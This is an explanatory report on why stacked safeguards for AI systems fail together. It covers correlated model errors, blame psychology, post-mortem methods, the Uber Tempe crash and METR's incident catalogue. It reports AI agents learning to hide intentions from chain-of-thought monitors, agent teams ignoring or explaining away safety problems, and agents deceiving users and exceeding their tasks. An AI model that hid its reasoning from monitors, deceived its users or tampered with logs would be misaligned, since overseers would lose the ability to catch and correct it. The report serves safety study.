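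Other studies have found similar results. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one widely used set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, wrong answers picked at random would match 33% of the time. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models which share more errors are worse at overseeing one another. If mistakes keep becoming more alike, upgrading both a model and its monitor could lower each one's miss rate while raising the share of misses they have in common.

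*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

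Of the 158 pairs of failing programs written with different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the faults were in two of the 15 conditions, where a program has to find the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents, including ones from different companies, instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger.

Voting still helped, as it had in 1986. The average program failed 387 times and the average trio 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst trio.

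*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) suggests why using different suppliers is a poor guarantee that safeguards will fail independently. Two separate companies can still train their models on much of the same public text, or build on the same base model. The article reports no new experiment, but its advice fits the measurements above. It recommends testing how often a particular pair of safeguards fails together instead of inferring independence from the suppliers' names.

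### Safeguards that change one another

In use, one safeguard can change how another behaves, so that a miss rate measured alone no longer applies.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found such an effect among AI agents. They asked either one agent or a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders, to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them meant an average cost of at least $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

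When the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the safety gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe, and when they did notice a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job.

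Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, a coder with authority to change any part of the system.

These agents were building a product under conflicting goals, so the gaps are not miss rates for monitors or reviewers. But they are a reason for an investigator to check how each safeguard was set up to rely on the others. Suppose the reviewer in the running example misses 10% when working alone but 30% when they know that a monitor has already checked the action. The chance that all three safeguards miss then rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 6,700. The reviewer would look careless on their record, even though the way the company arranged the work was part of the cause.

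Training can weaken a monitor too. Some monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, so they depend on the model writing down what it is doing. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used such a monitor's verdicts as part of the training reward. A little of this training made agents behave better, but with too much, they learned to hide their intentions in their written reasoning while still cheating at a significant rate.

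A monitor that relies on written reasoning could raise fewer alarms after training of this kind, and a company might take that as a good sign. If harm followed, the logs would show that the monitor missed it, even though nobody had changed the monitor. The cause would be the training, which had made the model's reasoning less informative.

The OpenAI researchers suggest that developers may have to refrain from training hard on the reasoning itself to keep such monitors useful. They call the downside of this restraint a "monitorability tax".

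Training that doesn't target misbehaviour can also make reasoning harder to monitor. In one experiment in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, a model had to keep track of coin flips, and a penalty for long reasoning led it to use abbreviations that a reader could not interpret with certainty.

### What test sets cannot show about an incident

Tests are usually too small to measure rare joint failures. If n harmful inputs produce no joint miss, the true joint miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. In one of Yang's three collections, none of the 129 harmful actions got past both the rules and any judge, which is compatible with a joint miss rate of up to 2.3%. Supporting the running example's figure of 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 harmful inputs with no joint miss. Butler and Finelli argued similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental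 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the extremely low failure rates needed in programs on which lives depend, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

The available phi measurements are also less informative about strong safeguards than about weak ones. If a safeguard misses nothing in a test, its phi with any other safeguard is undefined. If it misses only a few inputs, phi can vary widely between runs.

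The mix of test inputs matters as much as how many there are. Yang's rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in two collections and 53% in the third, which covered cloud services the rules were not written for. The guard model in the Vicuna experiments let through 3% of requests under one search and 19% under another that tried far fewer candidates. Before using a published miss rate in an investigation, an analyst has to check whether the harmful request resembles those in the test.

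Miss rates also depend on the version of the safeguard. One of Yang's judges missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, while an earlier version of the same model missed 21. Correlations varied less than miss rates. When Yang collected the verdicts again with different model versions, the judges' misses still overlapped heavily with one another and hardly at all with the rules' misses.

Even an accurate phi describes a large collection of inputs. An analyst can use it to work out how surprising it is that a second safeguard missed what the first one missed, but not to establish whether the monitor was running on the day of the incident or whether the request was a hard one. To establish those things, the analyst needs logs or has to run the same request through each safeguard again.

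Neither study of safeguard stacks included a human reviewer, so their results don't show whether people tend to miss the same harmful actions as AI judges. If people do, the last safeguard in the running example would add less protection than its own miss rate suggests.

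## Experiments on which failure people blame

After a joint failure, people tend to blame one safeguard, even when they know that every safeguard's failure was necessary. Formal measures of responsibility don't support singling one out, because they give each necessary failure the same score. Psychological studies suggest that people may be most likely to blame the most reliable safeguard.

### Equal scores for necessary failures

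In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote makes a difference. If five of the eleven votes had gone the other way, the result would have been 6–5 and each of the winner's six votes would have been decisive, so N is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 5–4 win, every winning vote is decisive, so N is 0 and each winning voter's responsibility is 1.

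A joint failure in the running example is like the 5–4 election. The classifier, the monitor or the reviewer could each have prevented the harm by catching it, so each miss scores 1. The score falls below 1 only if there were more misses than it took to let the harm through. Suppose five AI judges vote on each action, and harm gets through if at least three miss it. Each miss then scores 1 if exactly three judges miss the harm, and 1/3 if all five do.

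The Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint result among the contributors, also treats the three safeguards alike. To calculate it, the analyst adds the misses one at a time, notes what each one changes, and averages over every possible order. Harm occurs only when the last miss is added. Each safeguard's miss comes last in two of the six orders, so each safeguard gets 1/3. Neither calculation uses the safeguards' miss rates.

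Chockler and Halpern define blame as the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew or ought to have known. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle holds live bullets but not which one. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a reviewer with good reason to think that 1 in 1,000 requests on the screen was harmful would have a degree of blame of 1/1,000 for approving one. Calculating the reviewer's blame requires evidence about what they could see, and the miss alone doesn't provide it.

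People's intuitions follow the responsibility score to some extent. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, describes an experiment in which groups played a triangle-counting game. The score was better than two rival models at predicting how much responsibility participants gave to individual players. But the score can't explain a preference among three failures that all have a score of 1.

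### Why the rarer event seems to be the cause

A fire needs both oxygen and a lit match, yet people call the match the cause. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, tested this tendency in two experiments and recruited 480 online workers for each. In one story, a motion detector goes off only if two people are in the room. Suzy is supposed to be there, and whether Billy is supposed to be there depends on the version. Each participant read one version of one of four stories and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that Billy caused the outcome.

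The 426 people who passed the comprehension checks gave an average rating of 5.61 if Billy had broken a rule and 3.37 if he hadn't. The second experiment used unlikely events instead of forbidden ones, such as approval by a committee that almost never approves anything. The 370 people in that analysis gave the event an average rating of 5.58 when it was unlikely and 4.58 when it was likely.

The pattern reversed when either event was enough by itself. Billy's rating was then 3.25 if he had broken a rule and 4.18 if he hadn't. Unlikely events were rated 3.89 and likely ones 4.67. Icard and colleagues point out that a general urge to blame rule-breakers would not easily explain the reversal. If two safeguards both wrongly block a harmless request, and one block is enough, people following the same pattern would pick the safeguard that blocks more often.

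Their explanation is that people imagine alternatives to what happened, and that normal alternatives come to mind more easily. When people imagine that event C didn't happen, they ask whether the outcome would still have occurred. When they imagine that it did, they ask whether it would have been enough in other circumstances. For two events C and A that are both necessary, this gives

causal strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × 1 + P(C) × P(A).

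The rarer C is, the more weight the first term gets, and C always has the maximum score in that term. For three safeguards, the chance that the other two both miss replaces P(A). The classifier then scores 0.990, the monitor 0.950 and the reviewer 0.900, so the safeguard with the lowest miss rate looks most like the cause.

Morris, Phillips and colleagues measured the effect more finely in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (2019). In their scenario, a man wins a dollar only if he draws a green ball from one box and a blue ball from another. The researchers varied the chance of each colour from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points, and collected 4,964 ratings from 999 people across the 100 combinations. People agreed more strongly that the green ball caused the win when green was rarer, and less strongly when blue was rarer. The formula's predictions had a correlation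 of 0.73 with the average ratings.

The effect of green's rarity was much weaker between 30% and 80%, and the formula didn't predict a sharp change at certainty. A green ball that Joe was certain to draw got an average rating of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the trend at lower probabilities predicted at least 0.41. The experiment didn't cover probabilities below 10%, where the classifier and the monitor are.

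The drop at certainty suggests how a very bad safeguard might escape blame. If everyone knows that the reviewer approves everything, people may treat the approval as background, like oxygen in a fire. But rules can have the opposite effect. In an experiment that Icard and colleagues describe, administrative assistants were allowed to take pens from a desk but never did, while professors weren't allowed to but always did. When the pens ran out, people tended to say that the professor had caused the problem and the assistant hadn't. People might therefore blame a reviewer who breaks a rule by approving without reading, even if it happens every day, at least while they still take the rule seriously.

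*Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, an experiment with 1,008 people, found that breaking a rule raised a person's causal rating more when the other person whose action was necessary for the outcome had also broken a rule. People therefore don't seem to divide a fixed amount of causation between the two.

People don't always treat the least likely event as the main cause. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, asked 356 people about a player who drew a coloured ball from each of three urns, where the chances of drawing one were 5%, 50% and 95%. The player needed only two coloured balls to win. People gave the highest rating to the ball from the 50% urn and rated the other two about equally.

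Konuk and colleagues also asked about pairs of balls. Participants rated the 50% and 95% balls together as more of a cause than the 5% and 50% balls together, although the 5% and 95% balls had received similar ratings on their own. People seem to have judged each pair as a unit rather than adding up separate ratings. Those who rated the pairs first also gave lower ratings to the single balls. Asking "which safeguard failed?" before asking about combinations may therefore lead people to blame individual safeguards more.

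None of these experiments on how people choose a cause tested trained investigators. Most participants were online workers who spent a few minutes on short stories or games of chance, with no logs to examine and nothing at stake. Investigators can use the word "cause" more carefully, but the managers who read their reports and decide what to repair may react much as the participants did.

### A surprising miss from a reliable safeguard

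The usual measure of surprise, −log P, can be used to divide the surprise of a joint failure among the safeguards. If the misses are independent, their probabilities multiply, and because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, their surprises add up to the total. In base 2, the total for a 1-in-20,000 failure is 14.3 bits, about as surprising as 14 heads in a row from a fair coin. The classifier's miss contributes 6.6 bits, the monitor's 4.3 and the reviewer's 3.3.

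The table lists each safeguard's share of the surprise, its responsibility scores, and its estimated miss rate after the failure. The miss-rate estimates come from the earlier calculation that assumed independence.

| Safeguard | Miss rate before | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Share of surprise | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 1% | 1 | 1/3 | 46.5% | 1.1% |
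| Monitor | 5% | 1 | 1/3 | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| Reviewer | 10% | 1 | 1/3 | 23.3% | 25% |

The classifier's miss accounts for nearly half the surprise, but it barely changes the classifier's estimated miss rate. Although a miss on any one harmful demand is unlikely, a 1% miss rate implies about 200 misses in 20,000 such demands, so misses like this one are expected.

A surprising miss should lower trust in a safeguard only if the miss was more likely under some other plausible account of the safeguard. In the earlier model of sound and weak safeguards, a weak one was fifty times as likely to miss, so one miss was strong evidence of weakness. But the classifier's 1,000 tests have largely ruled out a 50% miss rate, at least on requests like those tested. Someone who reacts only to the surprise would spend the repair budget on the safeguard with the best record and the most evidence behind it.

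People may also find the joint failure less surprising than they should. In Fischhoff's *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (1985), people estimated the probability that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half consistently kept their estimate at or below the probability of the least likely event, and as a group they greatly overestimated the joint probability.

Suppose an analyst thinks that all three safeguards miss together by chance on 1% of demands, the same as the classifier's own miss rate. A common cause that lets through 2% of demands would then make a joint failure only twice as likely. With a 5% prior, the analyst would put the probability of a common cause at 0.001/(0.001 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 10%. With the correct chance rate of 1 in 20,000, the probability is 95%.

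### When the rare failure is the one to fix

The preference for abnormal causes may be useful even though it doesn't identify the weakest safeguard. Quillien (2020) argues that causal judgement is designed to find "portable" causes, meaning ones likely to produce the same outcome in many other circumstances. In Quillien's model, an event counts as a cause to the extent that it correlates with the outcome across the alternatives people imagine. The model was a better fit than other known models to the ratings that Morris and colleagues collected.

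If people imagine alternatives in proportion to their probability, the correlation with harm in the running example is 0.070 for the classifier's miss, 0.031 for the monitor's and 0.021 for the reviewer's. The classifier's is highest because harm follows 1 in 200 of its misses but only 1 in 2,000 of the reviewer's, so preventing one classifier miss prevents as much harm, on average, as preventing ten reviewer misses.

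As with the fault tree, that makes the classifier the best place to intervene if each prevented miss costs about the same, but not if the same money would halve any one of the miss rates. The argument for fixing the rare failure is strongest when someone can reverse a recent change, such as an update that made the classifier skip long documents. If the classifier is working as well as it ever has, there may be nothing to restore.

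A common cause removes most of this advantage. If an encoded script got past every safeguard, any one of them would have stopped the request if it had been able to decode the script. The company can add decoding to whichever safeguard is easiest to change, and the classifier's good record on ordinary requests is irrelevant to that choice.

### Causes missing from the list

People also tend to blame the causes they see listed. In a 1978 experiment described by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) in *Facts vs. Fears*, some students saw a fault tree of reasons a car might not start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and one for all other problems. Others saw the tree with three of the named branches missing. Everyone read that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities, and then estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each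 branch.

Students who saw a shortened tree should have counted the missing causes under "other". The table compares their answers with those implied by the answers for the full tree.

| Group | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first shortened tree | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, second shortened tree | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
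| Car mechanics, first shortened tree | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh given that, on the same shortened tree, the mechanics made 41% of the necessary increase and the students 16%. The two groups of mechanics were small, with 13 and 16 people, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

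Availability, the ease with which examples come to mind, seems to be part of the reason. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three explanations and identified availability as a broad threat to such estimates. Uncertainty about which category a cause belonged to could make the problem worse.

An incident form that lists only the classifier, the monitor and the reviewer could have the same effect. In the fault tree for the running example, a configuration error that bypassed all three had a 67% probability after harm occurred. If investigators whose form omitted this error made the same fraction of the needed adjustment as the mechanics did, they would assign about 27% to "other causes" and divide the remaining 73% among explanations that involve the listed safeguards. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all,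 so an incomplete list may make the whole system seem safer.

How a list divides up causes also matters. The original paper on the car experiments, reprinted in Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (2012), reports that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. A form with separate lines for the input and output classifiers but one line for human review could therefore lead people to suspect the classifiers more.

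These are probably the experiments on blame that apply best to trained investigators, because the mechanics were doing something close to their normal work. Engineers have also overlooked shared causes in practice. Slovic and colleagues cite the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the cables controlling several safety systems ran close together and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems.

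### Judging a decision by its result

When one of the safeguards is a person, investigators also have to judge whether that person decided sensibly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people can judge a decision without being swayed by its result. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides on heart surgery that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, although 8% of patients die from the operation. The average rating was 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died.

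Across matched pairs of cases, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 points higher. Participants rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs, the unsuccessful one higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. Everyone saw both versions, and many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answers, so the design probably understated the bias. A later replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), showed 692 people only one version each and found a larger effect. The effect appeared even among those who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

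Medical training doesn't remove the bias. A group of 181 doctors and medical students also showed it, though the more senior among them showed less of it. Experienced investigators may also be less prone to it, but they nearly always know that harm occurred before they start investigating.

An outcome can still be legitimate evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result may reveal something about what the decision-maker knew, if the person judging the decision doesn't have the same information. Suppose the reviewer in the running example approved a request after seeing a screen that nobody saved. The harm makes it somewhat more likely that the screen contained a warning. If investigators do have the exact screen and know how often such requests are harmful, the harm adds nothing to the case against that approval. The approval still counts as a miss when they estimate how often the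 reviewer will miss harmful requests in future.

People can likewise overlook a bad decision when the outcome is good. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people, including NASA staff, to judge a manager who had skipped checks before a spacecraft launch. Participants rated the manager about as highly when only luck had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong. In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk.

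In the running example, a near miss occurs when a harmful request gets past the classifier and the monitor, but the reviewer stops it. If we count each safeguard's result separately and still assume independence, the monitor's estimated miss rate rises from 5% to 9.5% and the reviewer's falls from 10% to 8.3%. The estimated chance of all three missing a harmful request rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 11,500. A company that records the event only as a success for its safeguards would leave the monitor's estimate at 5% and have no reason to revisit it.

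## How investigators gather evidence on each safeguard

Investigators can guard against some of these biases by following a set procedure and relying on records made before anyone knew harm would follow. The choice of procedure matters when several safeguards fail together, because some procedures lead investigators to only one of them.

### Four post-mortem methods

The simplest method, five whys, comes from Toyota's factories. The investigator asks why the accident happened, then asks why of each answer, stopping after about five. In the running example, an agent might have sent out customer data because the reviewer approved the action. The reviewer approved it within two seconds because 400 approvals were waiting. They had piled up because a colleague was on leave and nobody had arranged cover. The company then arranges cover, which is worth doing, but the investigator never examines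 the classifier or the monitor, and starting from either of them would have produced a different root cause. If three safeguards fail together, the investigator needs at least three chains of questions and has to check whether they lead to a common cause.

Why-because analysis, which the computer scientist Peter Ladkin and colleagues developed in the 1990s, allows for several causal chains. The investigator draws a graph of causes and applies two tests. Each cause must be one without which its effect would not have happened, and the listed causes of an effect must together be enough to produce it. All three misses pass the first test, so they go into the graph. If an encoded script explains all of them, it appears once, with an arrow to each miss. The second test can reveal unlisted causes. If the reviewer normally rejects text they can't read, the script isn't enough to explain the approval,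 and the investigator has to keep looking.

The first test can give the wrong answer when a second cause would have produced the same harm. Suppose the configuration error from the fault tree let a request through, but all three safeguards would have missed it anyway. The harm would have happened without the error, so the error fails the test, even though it is the reason nothing checked the request. Chockler and Halpern's responsibility score handles this case better because it gives the error a score of 1/2 instead of ruling it out.

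In Leveson's method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), investigators map everyone and everything that was supposed to control the hazard, from software to managers and regulators. They then work out what each was responsible for, what information it had, and why its behaviour seemed adequate at the time. In the running example, they might learn that both safeguards had been weakened by decisions that made sense to the people making them: engineers had made the monitor less sensitive because a person reviewed every action, and managers had shortened the reviews because the monitor also checked each action.

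CAST works well for finding shared causes of this kind, but it takes much longer than five whys and doesn't produce miss rates. It also doesn't help much in judging whether someone fell below a fair standard, because most decisions look reasonable once an investigator has reconstructed the reasons for them.

Many software companies hold blameless post-mortems, in which everyone assumes, sometimes wrongly, that the people involved meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew. They do this to get honest evidence, because a reviewer who expects to be fired is unlikely to admit approving requests unread, and investigators may have no other way to find out.

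### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

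| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The driver looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The label switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" |
| 2.5 | Volvo's own warning would have sounded, according to a simulation |
| 1.5 | The software places her partly in the car's path and plans to steer round her |
| 1.4 | Volvo's own brakes would have engaged, according to the simulation |
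| 1.2 | Steering round her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay on emergency braking begins |
| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The perception software detected Herzberg early but never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving across the road. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

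Uber had added the braking delay because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. The driver was supposed to take over during the delay, but the system gave no alert when it began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, and by then it could not. Perception and emergency braking amount to one safeguard, because the brakes could respond only to what the perception software had flagged.

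The car was a Volvo with its own warning and braking system, which turned off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and Volvo hadn't designed the brakes to choose between two sets of commands.

The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward it. Until about five months earlier, Uber had put a second person in each test car. It also had cameras facing its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and the NTSB found no evidence anyone had checked hers.

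The next table compares what might have happened if each safeguard had worked with its place in the NTSB's official statement of causes.

| Safeguard | State | If it had worked | Place in the statement of causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's perception software | Challenged and missed | Later software avoided the crash in Uber's simulation | Not named |
| Uber's emergency braking | Delayed, then restricted | A slower impact | Not named |
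| Volvo's braking | Switched off | No collision in 17 of 20 simulated versions, and under 10 mph in the rest | Not named |
| Driver | Challenged and missed | Probably no crash, or a milder one | Probable cause |
| Second person in the car | Absent | Unknown | Not named |
| Company oversight | Cameras on, videos rarely watched | Unknown | Contributing |

Volvo ran the simulation of its own brakes and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the result may overstate how well the brakes work. But in a separate track test with a crash dummy, the same model of car either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

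Removing the one-second delay alone would not have prevented the collision. Uber's system limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within those limits would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph.

The safeguards were not independent. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor an automated system less well when it rarely fails, so better software can make the human safeguard worse. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. A second person in the car might have noticed Herzberg or the phone.

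### Probable cause and prosecution

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture. They also included Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

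A but-for test wouldn't separate the probable cause from the other failures, since better perception software or Volvo's braking system would probably have prevented the death too. The NTSB's findings criticised both the software and the decision to switch off Volvo's system. The statement of causes covers them only in the general phrase about risk assessment, so someone who reads only that statement won't learn that the car had a second braking system.

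Uber never faced criminal charges. Polk (2019), the prosecutor reviewing the case, wrote in March that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. She advised police to investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

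Polk's letter declining to charge Uber came eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. Fox News reversed the order, reporting that prosecutors made the decision after the NTSB had concluded that Vasquez's inattention was the primary cause. The mix-up is understandable because "probable cause" sounds like a verdict on who was responsible, but the NTSB doesn't assign fault or blame.

### The moral crumple zone

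The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position Vasquez was in a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, even if they had little control over what went wrong. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

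Much of this fits the Tempe case. Uber chose to turn off Volvo's automatic braking, delay its own, remove the second person from the car and leave the videos mostly unwatched. It then relied on one person to monitor the automation, which people are known to do badly. The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

But Vasquez had more control than the operators Elish is most concerned about, and there is a good case for holding her responsible. Uber had trained her for about three weeks, banned phone use while driving, and dismissed some drivers who broke the rule. Arizona law also prohibits watching television while driving. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice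 Herzberg and react. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, which the NTSB considered clearly deliberate.

Holding the driver responsible doesn't clear Uber. It also doesn't settle what to repair, because a more careful driver would still have been alone in a car with the same software and no backup automatic braking. After the crash, Uber turned Volvo's automatic emergency braking back on, removed the braking delay from its own software, and changed that software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. It also returned to two people per car and installed cameras that alert a driver who looks away for several seconds.

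### Records of each safeguard

The NTSB could reconstruct the crash because the car had recorded so much data. To work out which safeguards were responsible for a joint failure, an investigator needs to know five things about each one.

| Question | Evidence in Tempe | What an AI company could record |
|---|---|---|
| Was it on? | Volvo's safety module recorded no activity | The version and settings in force |
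| Did the demand reach it? | The time of the first radar detection | One request number, logged at each safeguard |
| What did it return? | Every label and predicted path | The verdict, the score and the threshold |
| Who acted on it, and when? | Video of the driver's gaze, and the time she steered | What the reviewer saw, decided and when |
| How many comparable demands did it stop? | Only the number of drives on the route, about 50,000 | Harmful requests caught, by type |

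The last row is the easiest to neglect. Drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, but a count of drives doesn't show how many of those people the software handled safely. Uber's spot-checks of driver videos had a similar gap. The company identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule, but it kept records only of checks that found a violation, which creates the same selection problem as a file of accidents. Those 18 could be nearly all the drivers checked, if Uber made 20 checks, or hardly any of them, if it made 2,000.

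Investigators can use records to check what people say afterwards. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had logged no interaction. Her lawyers said in court that she had been looking at Uber's staff messaging app while the show played on a phone on the passenger seat, according to Fox News.

A recording can mislead too. The NTSB found that the road was much better lit than the car's video suggests. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before the impact, but police who returned at night could see an officer standing in for her from 637 feet away. The text in an AI system's log may likewise differ from what a safeguard received, for example if the monitor saw a shortened version of a long document, so the company should store the exact input to each safeguard.

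AI agents could also tamper with the evidence, and a log that an agent can edit is poor evidence of what the agent did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI systems, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, according to the summary in METR's *Updates*.

### Scoring partial failures

Investigators can learn from partial failures without waiting for all the safeguards to fail together. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor Program has calculated how close events at nuclear plants came to damaging the reactor core.

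Analysts enter the event into a model of the plant built from fault trees and similar diagrams. They set the failure probability to 1 for equipment that failed and leave it unchanged for equipment that worked, since that equipment might have failed on another day. The model then gives the probability of core damage under those conditions. If equipment was out of service but wasn't needed, analysts calculate how much its absence raised the probability of core damage over that period. Events that score at least 1 in a million generally count as precursors, and those that score at least 1 in 1,000 count as significant.

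In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. No accident followed, but the event was a significant precursor, scoring about 6 in 1,000.

An AI company could score its near misses in the same way. If a harmful request gets past the classifier and the monitor but the reviewer stops it, the score is the reviewer's miss rate, 10%. If someone turns the monitor off for a week in which 100 harmful requests arrive, the probability of at least one joint failure rises from 0.5% to 9.5%, so the week scores 9 percentage points even if nothing harmful got through.

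These scores depend on how often the safeguards miss the same things. In the earlier version of the example, the reviewer misses half of what gets past the other two safeguards, so the near miss scores 50%. An analyst who used the reviewer's solo miss rate instead would understate the seriousness of the event by a factor of five.

A precursor score measures how close an event came to causing harm, whereas the earlier Bayesian calculation revises the estimated miss rates. The reviewer's catch lowers the reviewer's estimated miss rate, but it doesn't lower the score for the near miss.

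### Investigating AI agents

The closest thing to a precursor list for AI agents is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. It accompanies METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the agents they use internally. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. The scoring tiers depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent.

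Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent's steps could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if companies had applied it. This is a judgement about what the logs contained, so it doesn't establish how often real monitors catch such behaviour.

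METR's scores rank incidents by severity and, unlike the nuclear scores, can't be converted into probabilities. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating and picked the 18 that seemed most interesting. Another 21 cases come from Anthropic's published reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's share may be large only because it published more detail. Claude Opus 4.7 placed the incidents within each tier, and seven of them came from Anthropic's report on that model.

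In July 2026 METR proposed how outside researchers should investigate serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents.

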